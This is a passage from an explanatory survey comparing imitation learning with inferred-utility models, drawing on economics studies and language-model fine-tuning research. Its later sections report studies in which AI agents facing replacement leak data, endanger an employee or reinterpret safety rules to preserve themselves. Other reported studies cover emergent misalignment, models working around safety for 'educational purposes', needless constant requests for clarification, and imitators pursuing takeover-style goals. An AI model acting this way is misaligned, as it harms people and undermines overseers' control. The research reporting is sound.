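2. Keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. The number α is small, and a smaller α keeps more candidates.
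3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of the remaining candidates gives it.
4. Take each action with that lowest probability. With whatever probability is left over, let the demonstrator choose, and update the weights on its choice.

Suppose two candidates remain on the morning of the closure. One gives the ring road 90% and the back road 10%, and the other gives them 20% and 80%. The lowest value is 20% for the ring road and 10% for the back road, so the imitator takes the ring road 20% of the time, the back road 10% of the time, and asks the courier the remaining 70%. On an ordinary morning both candidates give the bridge 100%, so it takes the bridge without asking.

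As long as the demonstrator's true policy is among the remaining candidates, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. If the demonstrator would never do something, the imitator won't either. The probability that the true policy is never eliminated is at least 1 − α/w, where w is the policy's prior weight. If w is one in a thousand and α is one in 100,000, this probability is at least 99%.

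Unlike the guarantees for DAgger, these results don't require the task to restart. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda contrast a learner that gets a new car after every crash with one that has only one car.

The price is the demonstrator's time. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, then on average

sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³

Because this sum is finite, the imitator asks less and less often, though it may never stop. But with three roads and the values of w and α above, the limit is about 7 × 10¹⁹, so we can't use it to predict when the questions will become rare. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the dependence on α³ unfortunate and don't know whether it can be improved.

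Their toy example needed far fewer questions than that. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients by deciding which of four features each restaurant should have, such as a Michelin star or plenty of vegetarian dishes. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which makes 531,441 candidate policies. A client quits if the recommendations clearly don't match these probabilities. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator asked the travel agent about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. A client needed a recommendation on only about 12,300 of those steps, so the agent had to make about 4% of the recommendations.

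The theory requires the true policy to be one of the candidates. It was in that example, but for a real person it probably won't be. We also have to set α well below a prior weight we don't know. If the candidates include all programs, many hybrids will remain. A hybrid 20 bits longer than a candidate with half the total weight has a weight of about one in two million, so an α of one in ten million keeps it. We should then expect the imitator to ask at almost every new event that is simple to describe. Nobody has found a practical way to run the method with such a large set. Cohen and colleagues suggest that comparing several trained models may be a step in the right direction, but hesitate to rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

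The method also triggers a question whenever its candidates disagree, even if the choice hardly matters. A utility model can be used to calculate the value of an answer. With *c* equally likely to be 0, 2 or 11, the best choice without asking loses 2 minutes on average, so finding out *c* is worth up to 2 minutes for one morning, or 40 if the closure lasts 20 mornings. If the courier says only that she would take the ring road, a policy model learns what to do at this closure, while a utility model learns that *c* is below 5, which also applies at other closures.

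### Exploring when the demonstrator knew more

A demonstrator who already knows a hidden fact doesn't show the learner how to discover it, but the learner can sometimes find it out by itself. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) uses a posterior over reward functions to decide when to explore.

In one example, an agent chooses between two doors, one hiding gold and the other a tiger. Opening the door to the gold has a utility of 10, opening the door to the tiger −100, and listening for the tiger −1. The demonstrator knows where the gold is and always opens the right door, so it never listens. To a learner that can't see what the demonstrator knows, these choices look random. If the learner imitates them, it opens a door at random and gets −45 on average, ignoring discounting. If listening always reveals the tiger, a learner that listens once and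 then opens the other door gets 9. If listening is right only 85% of the time, opening the door that seems safe after listening once gives −7.5 on average, so the learner should listen again.

Their method has three stages:

1. Use Bayesian IRL on the demonstrations to get a posterior over reward functions, while also inferring the hidden fact in each run.
2. Specify a prior for how costly it is to explore, because the demonstrations don't show this.
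3. Plan with the average reward, updating the probabilities of the hidden fact after each observation.

The learner never observes rewards while it acts, so its beliefs about them don't change and it can use a single average reward function throughout. The plan still accounts for changes in its beliefs about the tiger.

A separate experiment shows why the first-stage inference matters. The demonstrator preferred a penalty-free route, but it was unavailable 90% of the time. A version of IRL that ignored this treated the usual detour as a preference and learned a worse policy. When the method inferred which routes were available in each run, its policy matched one trained on the true rewards.

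In the second stage, the user expresses the reward for exploring as a fraction *k* of the highest possible reward. In the experiment with two doors, the learner listened more, took fewer risks and found the gold more often as *k* approached 1. At *k* = 1, listening was as good as finding gold, so the learner never opened a door. A larger maze with image input gave similar results. A middle range of *k* values led to about as much exploration as a hand-built reward. Without any prior on exploration, the learner started by choosing a door at random.

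Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could solve the problem without knowing how much utility exploring loses. They also assume that the user knows which actions are safe to explore with, and in their experiments they gave the learner the correct formula for updating its beliefs about the hidden fact. The learner got its goal from the demonstrations, but it relied on the user for the part of the utility function that determined how carefully to pursue that goal.

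### Whether an imitator of a planner becomes a planner

A flexible policy model trained on a person's actions might learn to plan, because planning is part of how the person chose those actions. Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that this could be dangerous. If the model favours simple explanations, it should come close to the process behind human decisions, but it is unlikely to learn that process exactly. It might therefore plan towards goals that differ from the person's, and seek other things, such as resources, as a means to them. In Krueger's example, a person plans only a limited time ahead, or has a utility with an upper limit, and the model learns to plan without that limit.

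He is unsure how much this matters and lists reasons why it might not. The person may know things the model doesn't, in which case the model may arrive at a very different solution. Small mistakes in imitation may be harmless. Developers could also restrict the model so that it can't plan.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply to a stronger version of the argument. According to this version, "achieve X optimally" is a simpler description than "achieve X as a human would", so the imitator would adopt it wherever human actions look optimal. In similar situations, it would then pursue X optimally, which typically means taking control of humanity and all its resources.

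They have two main objections. The first is that nobody has ever behaved optimally in this sense. Even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from someone who takes over the world to make sure the paper succeeds. The second is that a predictor has to explain all its data together, and it is simpler to suppose that people always act like people than that they act like perfect optimisers in a few situations. They also consider whether a model might settle on a wrong explanation because it closely resembles the right one. They answer that training selects explanations by how well they fit the data, so a capable learner would probably make the small correction.

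This is a good reply when the difference shows up in the data, but in Krueger's example it doesn't have to. Suppose a shopkeeper plans one year ahead, and everything she has had the chance to buy pays for itself within months. A model in which she plans 50 years ahead predicts the same purchases. If she had also turned down a machine that pays for itself after three years, the 50-year model would have wrongly predicted that she'd buy it, and training could have corrected the model. Without such an offer in the records, training can't correct it, and only the learner's preference for some explanations over others can favour the right horizon.

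Cohen and Hutter also note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be imitating people very poorly. They add that very few people would accept human extinction even if they had such control. The first point is weaker than it looks, because nobody in the data had the opportunity, just as the cook with the gas hob never had a pan with a timer. Cohen's own theorem also implies that a Bayesian imitator can't rule out a hybrid that acts like a person until some new event and like an optimiser afterwards. The theorem guarantees this hybrid only a small share of the weight, which is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's "probably".

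Neither Krueger nor Cohen and Hutter report an experiment on this question. One could train an imitator on demonstrators who plan a known number of steps ahead, leaving out of the training data every choice that this limit affected, and then give the imitator such a choice to see how far ahead it plans.

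## Testing both kinds of model on people in changed conditions

Researchers give simulated demonstrators a utility function, but people may not have a stable one. Therefore, only experiments can show whether inferred utilities predict people's behavior better than a direct mapping does once conditions change. Economists have worked on this for decades because governments want to know how people will respond to untried policies.

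### The Lucas critique

Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) criticised the large statistical models that economists used to compare government policies. These models contain equations, fitted to past data, for how much people spend, invest and charge, so they are in effect policy models of whole populations. To evaluate a new tax, an economist would change the tax in the model and keep the equations the same. Lucas objected that the equations describe decision rules that people chose based on what they expected to happen. If the government acts differently, people's expectations change, and so do their decision rules.

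One of his examples is household spending. A household spends a fixed share of its *permanent income*, meaning the steady income that would be worth as much as the income it expects to receive. It can't tell which changes in its income will last, so it forecasts future income from past incomes, giving older ones less weight:

forecast = (1 − λ) × (this year's income + λ × last year's + λ² × the year before's + …)

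The best value of λ depends on how much of the variation in income is lasting. If lasting and temporary changes have the same variance, λ is 0.38, and an unexpected extra dollar this year raises the forecast by 62 cents. If temporary changes have 100 times the variance, λ is 0.90 and the same dollar raises the forecast by 10 cents.

Suppose an economist fits a spending equation during a period when most changes in income are lasting, and the government then starts paying one-off tax rebates. The equation predicts that households will spend a large part of each rebate, but households that understand the policy will save most of it, even though their tastes haven't changed.

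Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short run. Forecasters kept adjusting them, for example by lowering an equation's constant term after several predictions in a row had been too high. A model adjusted this way can predict the next quarter accurately and still be useless for judging a new policy.

The argument assumes that people notice the new policy and work out what it means for them. The spending example also assumes *rational expectations*, meaning that people act on the true probabilities. Lucas expected people to adapt slowly in most cases, so the old rule may still predict their behavior well for a while, as it did for the courier who hadn't heard that the bridge was closed.

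Followers of Lucas try to avoid the problem by basing their models on "deep parameters" such as tastes and technology, which they expect to stay the same. Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) disputes that this makes the models immune. An estimated taste can also contain traces of the old conditions, just as an inferred reward can through potential shaping. The critique is therefore a good reason to distrust a fitted decision rule after a policy change, but we need evidence to know whether a utility model does better.

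### Forecasting the use of a railway before it opened

In the early 1970s, San Francisco was building the Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) railway. Planners usually forecast travel with *gravity models*, which assume that the flow of people between two zones rises with the size of the zones and falls with the travel time between them. In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, McFadden (2002) recalls that it was very hard to get a relevant answer about a new railway from such a model. He proposed modelling each traveller's choice instead, and chose BART as the test because nobody had ridden it.

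His method gives each way of travelling a utility based on attributes such as time and cost. It then predicts choices with the softmax formula, in which each option's probability is proportional to exp(utility). In this model, choices vary because people's tastes differ, not because people make mistakes.

Suppose the records of car and bus trips show that each minute lowers utility by 0.04 and each dollar by 0.4, so saving an hour is worth $6 to a commuter. A car trip takes 30 minutes and costs $2, so its utility is −2.0. A bus trip takes 50 minutes and costs $1, so its utility is −2.4. The formula predicts that 60% will drive and 40% will take the bus. Now a railway opens, and a train trip takes 40 minutes and costs $1.50. Its utility is −2.2, and the predicted shares become 40% for the car, 33% for the train and 27% for the bus. We can make this forecast without any record of a train trip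 because the train is a new combination of time and cost, which already have weights. The forecast leaves out anything commuters like or dislike only about trains.

McFadden's team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973, made its forecasts, and interviewed the people in the larger 1973 survey again in 1975, when BART was running. The table shows how they travelled to work:

| | Forecast | Actual | Forecast minus actual |
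|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 points |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 points |
| Shared car | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 points |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 points |

The official forecast for BART was about 15%. McFadden attributes it to a loose use of gravity models and some "BART boosterism", so the forecast isn't a fair measure of how well the best alternative method could have done.

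McFadden says that his team was partly right for the wrong reasons. It overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and how many would keep using the bus. The formula may have contributed to the error about buses. In the example above, the train takes the same proportion of travellers from the car as from the bus. If real commuters consider a train a closer substitute for a bus than for a car, the formula predicts too many bus riders. The forecast put about 4% of commuters in the wrong category, and the error was smallest for the train, which nobody had used when the forecast was made.

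### Predicting the effect of a school subsidy

In 1997 Mexico began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor families whose children attended school regularly. The benefits were about a quarter of the average family's income. To evaluate the programme, Mexico randomly assigned 320 villages to receive it and 186 to serve as controls. In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) used this trial to test a utility model. They fitted the model only to families not receiving the subsidy, meaning those in the control villages and those in the other villages before payments began. They then forecast school attendance with the subsidy and compared the forecast with actual attendance.

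None of these families had ever been paid to send a child to school, so the records contained no direct evidence about subsidies. But many children could earn a wage, which their parents gave up by sending them to school. Suppose a family has an income of 1,000 pesos and a child who could earn 300. With a subsidy of 100, the family would have 1,100 pesos if the child goes to school and 1,300 if the child works. A family with an income of 1,100 and a child who could earn 200 has the same choice without any subsidy, and the records show what families like that do.

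A policy model that maps income and child wages to attendance could make the same forecast, as long as somebody enters the subsidised family's income and child wage as 1,100 and 200 instead of 1,000 and 300. This adjustment comes from economic theory and assumes that parents treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of wages. Todd and Wolpin's full model needs a utility function because the parents in it also plan ahead. Each year they decide whether to have another child, and which of their children will study, work or stay at home.

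The forecasts of attendance at ages 12 to 15 were within 1 percentage point of the actual rates, which were around 75% for girls and 76% for boys. Most of these children would have gone to school without the subsidy, so predicting the change it caused is a harder test. For girls, the model predicted an increase of 10.1 points in the subsidised villages, and the trial's estimates ranged from 7.9 to 10.3 depending on the method. For boys, it predicted an increase of about the same size, but the measured effect was smaller and usually not distinguishable from zero. The model also overestimated attendance by 7 to 8 points among children who had finished primary school but were behind for their age.

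Todd and Wolpin made these forecasts after the trial, with the outcomes set aside, and published the study in 2006 as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*. Researchers can also use such a model to compare programmes that nobody has run. In the 2003 version, paying only for grade 6 and above, at the same total cost, increased the predicted gain in schooling by about a quarter. The trial can't confirm this forecast, but makes it more believable for girls than for boys.

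The subsidy study didn't include a competing policy model, but Todd and Wolpin mention two earlier studies that compared the two approaches. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise studied a firm that offered workers over 55 a bonus to retire in 1982. From data that predated the offer, a model of workers who plan ahead predicted the departures better than a statistical model without an explicit utility function. Keane and Wolpin used data on men aged 16 to 26 to forecast which jobs those men, and others born around the same time, would hold at ages 27 to 44. The utility model forecast white-collar employment better than the statistical model did, but blue-collar employment worse. So the utility model was clearly better only in the study where an employer had changed the incentives.

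### Risky choices in 44 groups of people

Liang (2025) notes in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that machine-learning methods can now predict many economic choices better than classic economic models. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022), Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues tested whether this advantage holds when the setting changes. They collected data on 44 groups of people from 14 earlier papers. Each person had stated a *certainty equivalent* for lotteries with two possible prizes, meaning the sure amount of money they valued as much as the lottery.

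They compared two utility models with two general-purpose learning methods. *Expected utility* has one parameter here, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value. *Cumulative prospect theory* has four. Two describe how people value gains and losses, and two describe how they distort probabilities, so the model includes a theory of mistakes as well as preferences. The learning methods were a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and kernel regression, which predicts from similar lotteries in the data.

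When the researchers fitted and tested the models on the same group, both learning methods beat both utility models in 38 of the 44 groups. The advantage was small. Prospect theory's average error was 1.06 times that of the random forest, and expected utility's was 1.21 times. The researchers then fitted each model to one group and tested it on another, for every pair of groups. This time the learning methods did worse, with errors at the 95th percentile about twice those of the utility models.

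The learning methods did worse mainly when the lotteries changed, rather than the people. This suggests that their main problem wasn't picking up quirks of one group that don't apply to another. Thirty of the groups came from a single study in different countries, and nearly all of these had considered the same 27 lotteries. Among these 30 groups, the utility models and the learning methods had nearly the same range of errors.

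Suppose the only data point is a lottery that pays $10 or nothing with equal probability, which people value at $3. Both expected utility and a decision tree can fit that value perfectly. The next lottery pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. The decision tree still predicts $3, because that is the only value in its training data. Expected utility predicts just under $11, because it calculates the value from the new prizes and probabilities.

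Three of the 44 groups had considered lotteries with fixed prizes, where only the probabilities varied. In a simple summary of the results, the random forest's error was about 5.5 times that of prospect theory after training on one of these groups, and 1.4 times after training on one of the other groups. Training on three groups instead of one also reduced the utility models' advantage. This agrees with the evidence from robots that varied demonstrations can make up for a policy model's lack of theory.

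Wu (2026), in *Computational Methods in Economics*, includes a revised version of the study and calls the evidence "suggestive". All of it comes from one kind of choice with three numbers as inputs, and the study used standard learning methods with no other information about people.

### A language model trained on human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tested a policy model with far broader training. Their model, Centaur, is based on Llama 3.1 70B, a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. They trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out in words, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Given a description of an experiment and what a participant has done so far, Centaur assigns a probability to each possible next choice. It has no explicit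 utility function.

The table shows the average logarithmic loss on people and experiments that were not in the training data. Lower scores are better. The cognitive models are existing psychological models built for a particular kind of task.

| | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
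| Familiar task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A loss of 0.44 means Centaur gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. The new story replaced spaceships looking for treasure with magic carpets but kept the structure of the task. The third option was added to a game in which people learn from experience which option gives the highest reward. The cognitive model hardly transferred to the three-option version, since guessing at random would score 1.10. A model with an explicit theory of behaviour can therefore transfer worse than a policy model when its theory is too narrow.

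Centaur's tests were easier than McFadden's BART forecast in one respect. Centaur received the participant's earlier choices in the same altered experiment before predicting each new one, so it could use them to infer how that person was responding. McFadden had to forecast what people would do before any of them had used the new railway.

A harder test is to have Centaur generate a whole session, using its own earlier choices as input. Binz and colleagues did this with a two-option game and found that Centaur earned about as much as people (54.1 against 52.8 points) and explored to a similar degree. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur predicted single choices well but was much worse at generating realistic behaviour, including in the same kind of game. The paper also tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must discover a sorting rule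 that changes without warning. Psych-101 doesn't include this test, and a model designed for it beat Centaur at both prediction and simulation.

Other critics suspected that Centaur mostly continues patterns in a participant's past choices. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026), two earlier studies of four experiments each found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when researchers removed the task instructions or everything except the past choices. Oh and Gobet ran a broader test with smaller models trained on the same data. When they replaced the details of what participants saw and the results of their choices with generic words, the models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and did worse than chance. This shows that the models use this information, although the drop may be partly because the altered descriptions were unlike anything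 in the training data.

Oh and Gobet's results on unfamiliar experiments are a more serious problem for using such models in new conditions. All fourteen of their models beat the best untrained language model in the study when predicting new people in familiar experiments, but only three did so on 18 experiments from outside the training collection. Model size made little difference in familiar experiments, where 600 million parameters could be enough to match their reproduction of Centaur, but larger models were clearly better in unfamiliar ones. Oh and Gobet conclude that the range of experiments in the training data limits these models, and that more participants in the same experiments would add little.

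*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition and could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that similar outputs don't show that a system works like a person. According to *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026), Centaur does the same task in all 160 experiments: it finishes a story about somebody else taking part in one.

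The original article by Binz and colleagues partly answers the objection. In one experiment, participants had to predict either another person's moves or those of an artificial agent with matching statistics. Centaur predicted the human moves with 64% accuracy and the artificial ones with 35%. This shows that the trained model is specific to human behaviour, but it doesn't rule out that the same training method would fit other data equally well. For prediction, the lack of a mechanism matters only if it causes errors when conditions change, so settling the objection requires tests in such conditions.

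*Cross-Centaur* (2026) sets a stricter task. The model gets a record of how a person behaved in one experiment and a description of a second, then predicts what that person will do in the second. This is closer to the courier problem because all the evidence about the person comes from the old situation.

The lottery study and the Centaur study tested very different policy models, which may explain why their results seem to conflict on which kind of model transfers better. The random forest was usually trained on one set of lotteries, whereas Centaur was trained on 160 experiments and a large share of what people have written about their choices. The utility models did well when they already contained the attributes that changed, such as prizes or travel times, and Centaur did well when the new experiment resembled some of those it was trained on. We often can't tell beforehand which of these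 conditions holds in a new case, so it is worth testing both models on the kind of change we care about.

### A protocol for testing forecasts

Suppose an employer has a year of records showing whether each of 400 employees drove to work or took a free bus. The price of parking varied from day to day, but the bus was always free. The employer plans to charge $1 for the bus and wants to know how many people will still take it. A fair test of the two models would go like this:

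1. Choose one feature to change, here the bus fare, and leave everything else alone.
2. Fit both models to the same records and freeze them. Give both the same description of the new situation, including the fare.
3. Write down each model's probabilities for every employee, with and without the fare. Add a simple forecast for comparison, such as no change. Deposit all of them with somebody else before the fare starts.
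4. Charge a randomly chosen half of the employees for a month.
5. Score the forecasts on both halves, keeping the first few days separate from the rest.
6. Refit both models to some of the new records and test them on the others, to find out how accurate a forecast could have been.

Changing only one feature makes it possible to tell what caused a bad forecast. If the employer also moved the bus stop, the mistake could be in the value placed on money or on walking, and two errors could cancel out, as some of McFadden's may have done. Random assignment serves the same purpose as in Mexico. If it rains all month, both halves will drive more, but the difference between them will still measure the effect of the fare. Scoring the first days separately shows whether people need time to adjust, as Lucas expected.

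Suppose 60% of employees took the bus before, and 50% of those who have to pay still take it. The utility model, which learned the value of a dollar from parking charges, forecast 45%. The policy model forecast 60% because the fare had never varied in its data. Their logarithmic losses are close, at 0.698 and 0.714, because most of each loss comes from the uncertainty of individual choices. Even a perfect forecast of 50% would have scored 0.693, and the policy model's loss exceeds that minimum by about four times as much as the utility model's does. The difference is clearer in the predicted effect of the fare. The utility model predicted a drop of 15 points and the policy model predicted no drop, while the actual drop was 10 points.

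The employer shouldn't conclude from this that utility models are better in general, because the test covered only one change, however many choices the employees made after it. A different change, such as a new bus with wireless internet, might favour a policy model trained on the habits of commuters elsewhere.

Repeating the test with different changes gives a record of how wrong each model tends to be. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues show how to turn such a record into a guarantee about the next error. In its simplest form, if we have 19 past errors and the next change is drawn from the same population of changes, the chance that the next error exceeds all 19 is at most 1 in 20. The guarantee doesn't apply to a change more radical than those in the record, and the record must include failed predictions. McFadden's 6.3% forecast is famous, but *Why was BART's Ridership Forecast for Millbrae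 Station So Wildly Off-Base?* (Dawid, 2017) describes a later forecast of 16,500 weekday riders for a station that had only 7,000 fourteen years after it opened.

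## Training language models on demonstrations

A language model learns in stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next *token*, meaning a word or part of a word, across an enormous collection of text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer trains it further on prompts paired with good answers, which people or other models have written. As *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes, this is behavioural cloning. The writer of the answers is the demonstrator, and for an answer y₁, y₂, … to a prompt x, the loss is

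L(π) = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

This is the same logarithmic loss used to train robot policies. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also connects fine-tuning to behavioural cloning.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a Markov decision process with the reward function missing. The state is the text so far, and an action is the next token. The transition law just adds that token to the text, so it is the same in every conversation. New situations are mostly unfamiliar states, such as prompts unlike any in the examples. They also arise when a model works as an *agent* that uses tools such as email, because the replies it gets depend on the world outside the text.

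Suppose every training example about threatening letters shows an assistant declining to write one. The assistant may decline because the letter would frighten someone, or because it avoids threatening language altogether. These explanations imply different responses to a novelist who needs a threatening letter for a plot. Both fit the examples equally well and give the same loss, so something other than these examples must determine how the model responds to the novelist.

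### Identical examples with different explanations

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to control this choice. Some developers write a *model spec*, a document that describes how their model should behave and sometimes why. Li and colleagues added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that trains the model on synthetic documents about its spec. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents include internal memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies.

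Their simplest experiment was about cheese:

1. Write two specs with the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One explains them by a preference for affordable things, the other by a preference for things associated with American culture.
2. Train one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on documents about each spec.
3. Fine-tune both copies on exactly the same chat transcripts, which express the cheese preferences.
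4. Test both copies on subjects that the transcripts don't cover.

The copy with the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The copy with the American documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both had learned from the same demonstrations, so these can't explain the difference.

In one control, Li and colleagues gave some models the documents and then ordinary instruction training without the cheese transcripts. These models generalised less well than those that received both the documents and the transcripts, so the transcripts mattered too. The Decoder reports another control, in which a value and a behaviour merely appeared together in the training data. This wasn't enough; the documents had to explain the behaviour as a consequence of the value.

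Bayes' rule gives a rough account of these results. The affordability and America explanations predict the cheese transcripts equally well, so the transcripts don't change the odds between them, but documents the model read beforehand can make one of them more likely. Bayes' rule also explains why attribution matters, since a liking for cream cheese is evidence of a concern for affordability only if the model has learned that this concern leads to liking cream cheese. This account describes the pattern rather than the mechanism, because a neural network isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator. The experiment was also deliberately simple, in that Li and colleagues chose both the values and the examples that fitted them.

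### From conversations to harmful actions

A harder test used an AI agent that handled a company's email. The agent learned from the messages that the company might replace it, and it could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations with one question and one answer. In the test, the agent had to use tools over a long series of messages and discover the opportunity by itself, and acting well meant accepting its own replacement.

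The spec for this test explained why a fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify harmful means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Li and colleagues compared their method with fine-tuning on answers that include written reasoning, as in the supervised stage of OpenAI's *deliberative alignment*. The table shows how often each model took a harmful action, averaged over the test scenarios:

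| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The documents made much more difference to the older Qwen2.5 model than to Qwen3, where fine-tuning on reasoning had already removed most of the harmful actions. For both models, training on the documents and then fine-tuning on answers without reasoning worked better than fine-tuning only on answers with reasoning. This could help developers who monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble and don't want to train on it directly, in case that makes it less revealing.

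Li and colleagues then varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000, with the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Models trained on the documents did better at every number of examples. On Qwen2.5, they matched models trained without the documents using about 40 times fewer examples. On Qwen3, they needed about 60 times fewer examples for answers without reasoning and 10 times fewer for answers with reasoning. These figures don't count the training on the documents, and the experiment had only one training run for each condition.

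The advantage can also disappear. With enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 took almost no harmful actions whether or not it had read the documents. Rates this close to zero leave little room for a difference, so a harder test might still show one. But the result makes sense if the documents help by supplying reasons that the short answers lacked, because examples with written reasoning supply them too.

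### Rules and explained values

If explanations help, a developer still has to decide how much of a spec to devote to them. More detailed rules would cover more cases, while an explanation might let the model work out what to do in cases that no rule covers. Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the values behind each rule, and the third split the rules into many subrules until it was as long as the second. They used the same amount of training data for all three.

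Subrules and explained values both reduced harmful behaviour. They differed more clearly in how often a model reinterpreted a safety rule to justify doing harm. The Decoder gives the example of a model that describes its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action a rule is meant to prevent. For Qwen2.5, such reasoning fell from 20% with plain rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explained values. For Qwen3, it fell from 6% to 2% and 0% respectively.

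A rule against irreversible actions is equally consistent with protecting the company's data and with preserving the model itself, at least until those aims conflict. An explanation can exclude self-preservation directly, but a subrule does so only if its writer thought of the case. Detailed rules still helped, and the experiment doesn't show that a developer should replace them with values.

### Other attempts at midtraining

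In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, Google DeepMind researchers tried a similar method on Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model. Fine-tuning on examples improved results on every safety test to some extent, although the examples were single exchanges and most of the tests weren't. Fine-tuning on documents about the desired traits improved results on most of the tests and often added to the effect of the examples. The team spent many weeks without a positive result, and several versions damaged the model's other abilities. Early versions could list the traits they were supposed to have before they reliably showed them in conversation, so being able to state what a spec contains isn't enough to produce the behaviour.

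OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reported a negative result. The researchers trained three copies of a model similar to o4-mini, one on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose well, one on the same number about systems that choose badly, and one on neither. All three then had reasoning training, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies scored in the expected order. In realistic chats, the copies trained on the two sets of documents usually scored about the same, and on agent tasks all three did equally well on average.

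This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, because the documents were different. They told stories about how various AI systems behave, and no later stage demonstrated the behaviour in the stories. But the result raises the question of whether the effect of Li and colleagues' method would survive reinforcement learning, which they haven't tested. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that even ordinary training can undo such an effect. The advantage a model gained from their documents disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning.

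### Narrow examples with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one subject may change its behaviour on many others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure computer code. The models then also gave harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions about topics such as power and society, an effect now known as *emergent misalignment*. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews later studies, in which fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations had the same effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Even a tiny change to a model's weights could produce it.

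*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that after Llama 3.3 70B was fine-tuned on risky financial advice, its share of misaligned answers in a general test rose from 0% to 40.7%. Its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

The financial examples fit at least two descriptions of the demonstrator. It may give reckless advice about money, or it may not care whether its advice hurts people. Only the second predicts bad answers about anything else. The fine-tuned model behaved partly as if it had inferred this broader trait, just as the cheese models carried affordability over to fashion. But a model that had fully adopted the trait would presumably give bad answers more than 40.7% of the time. Fine-tuning also changed answers to some questions much more than others, so calling the change a "trait" is a convenient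 simplification.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for the source of this unevenness. They used the model's internal activity on each question before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would get bad answers afterwards. What the model had already learned therefore influenced how far the new behaviour spread. They also tried different learning schedules to find one that fitted the narrow data equally well without the broad damage, but found no strong example.

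Training on harmless examples can also make a model less safe. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models only on mathematics problems with long written reasoning. The models became better at science and programming, but also more willing to answer dangerous requests. Their reasoning included excuses such as "for educational purposes" before they answered. Safety declined much less when the training solutions left out the reasoning, which suggests that the models had learned a general habit of working around obstacles.

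A Google DeepMind team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they wrote examples in which it did. The resulting model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Each example was sensible, but all the requests were unclear, so the examples fit "always ask" as well as "ask when the request is unclear." Examples of clear requests answered directly would distinguish the two rules, and the team found that mixing in ordinary training data helped a lot with problems of this kind.

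Such habits don't always show up in a test score. Many of the team's examples opened by validating the user's feelings, and the team suspected that this taught the model to agree with delusions. When they removed those examples, the share of the model's answers that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%, but its score on the delusion test hardly changed. To find unwanted habits, they now have a language model search the whole dataset for repeated patterns before training.

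### Learning from rewards instead of examples

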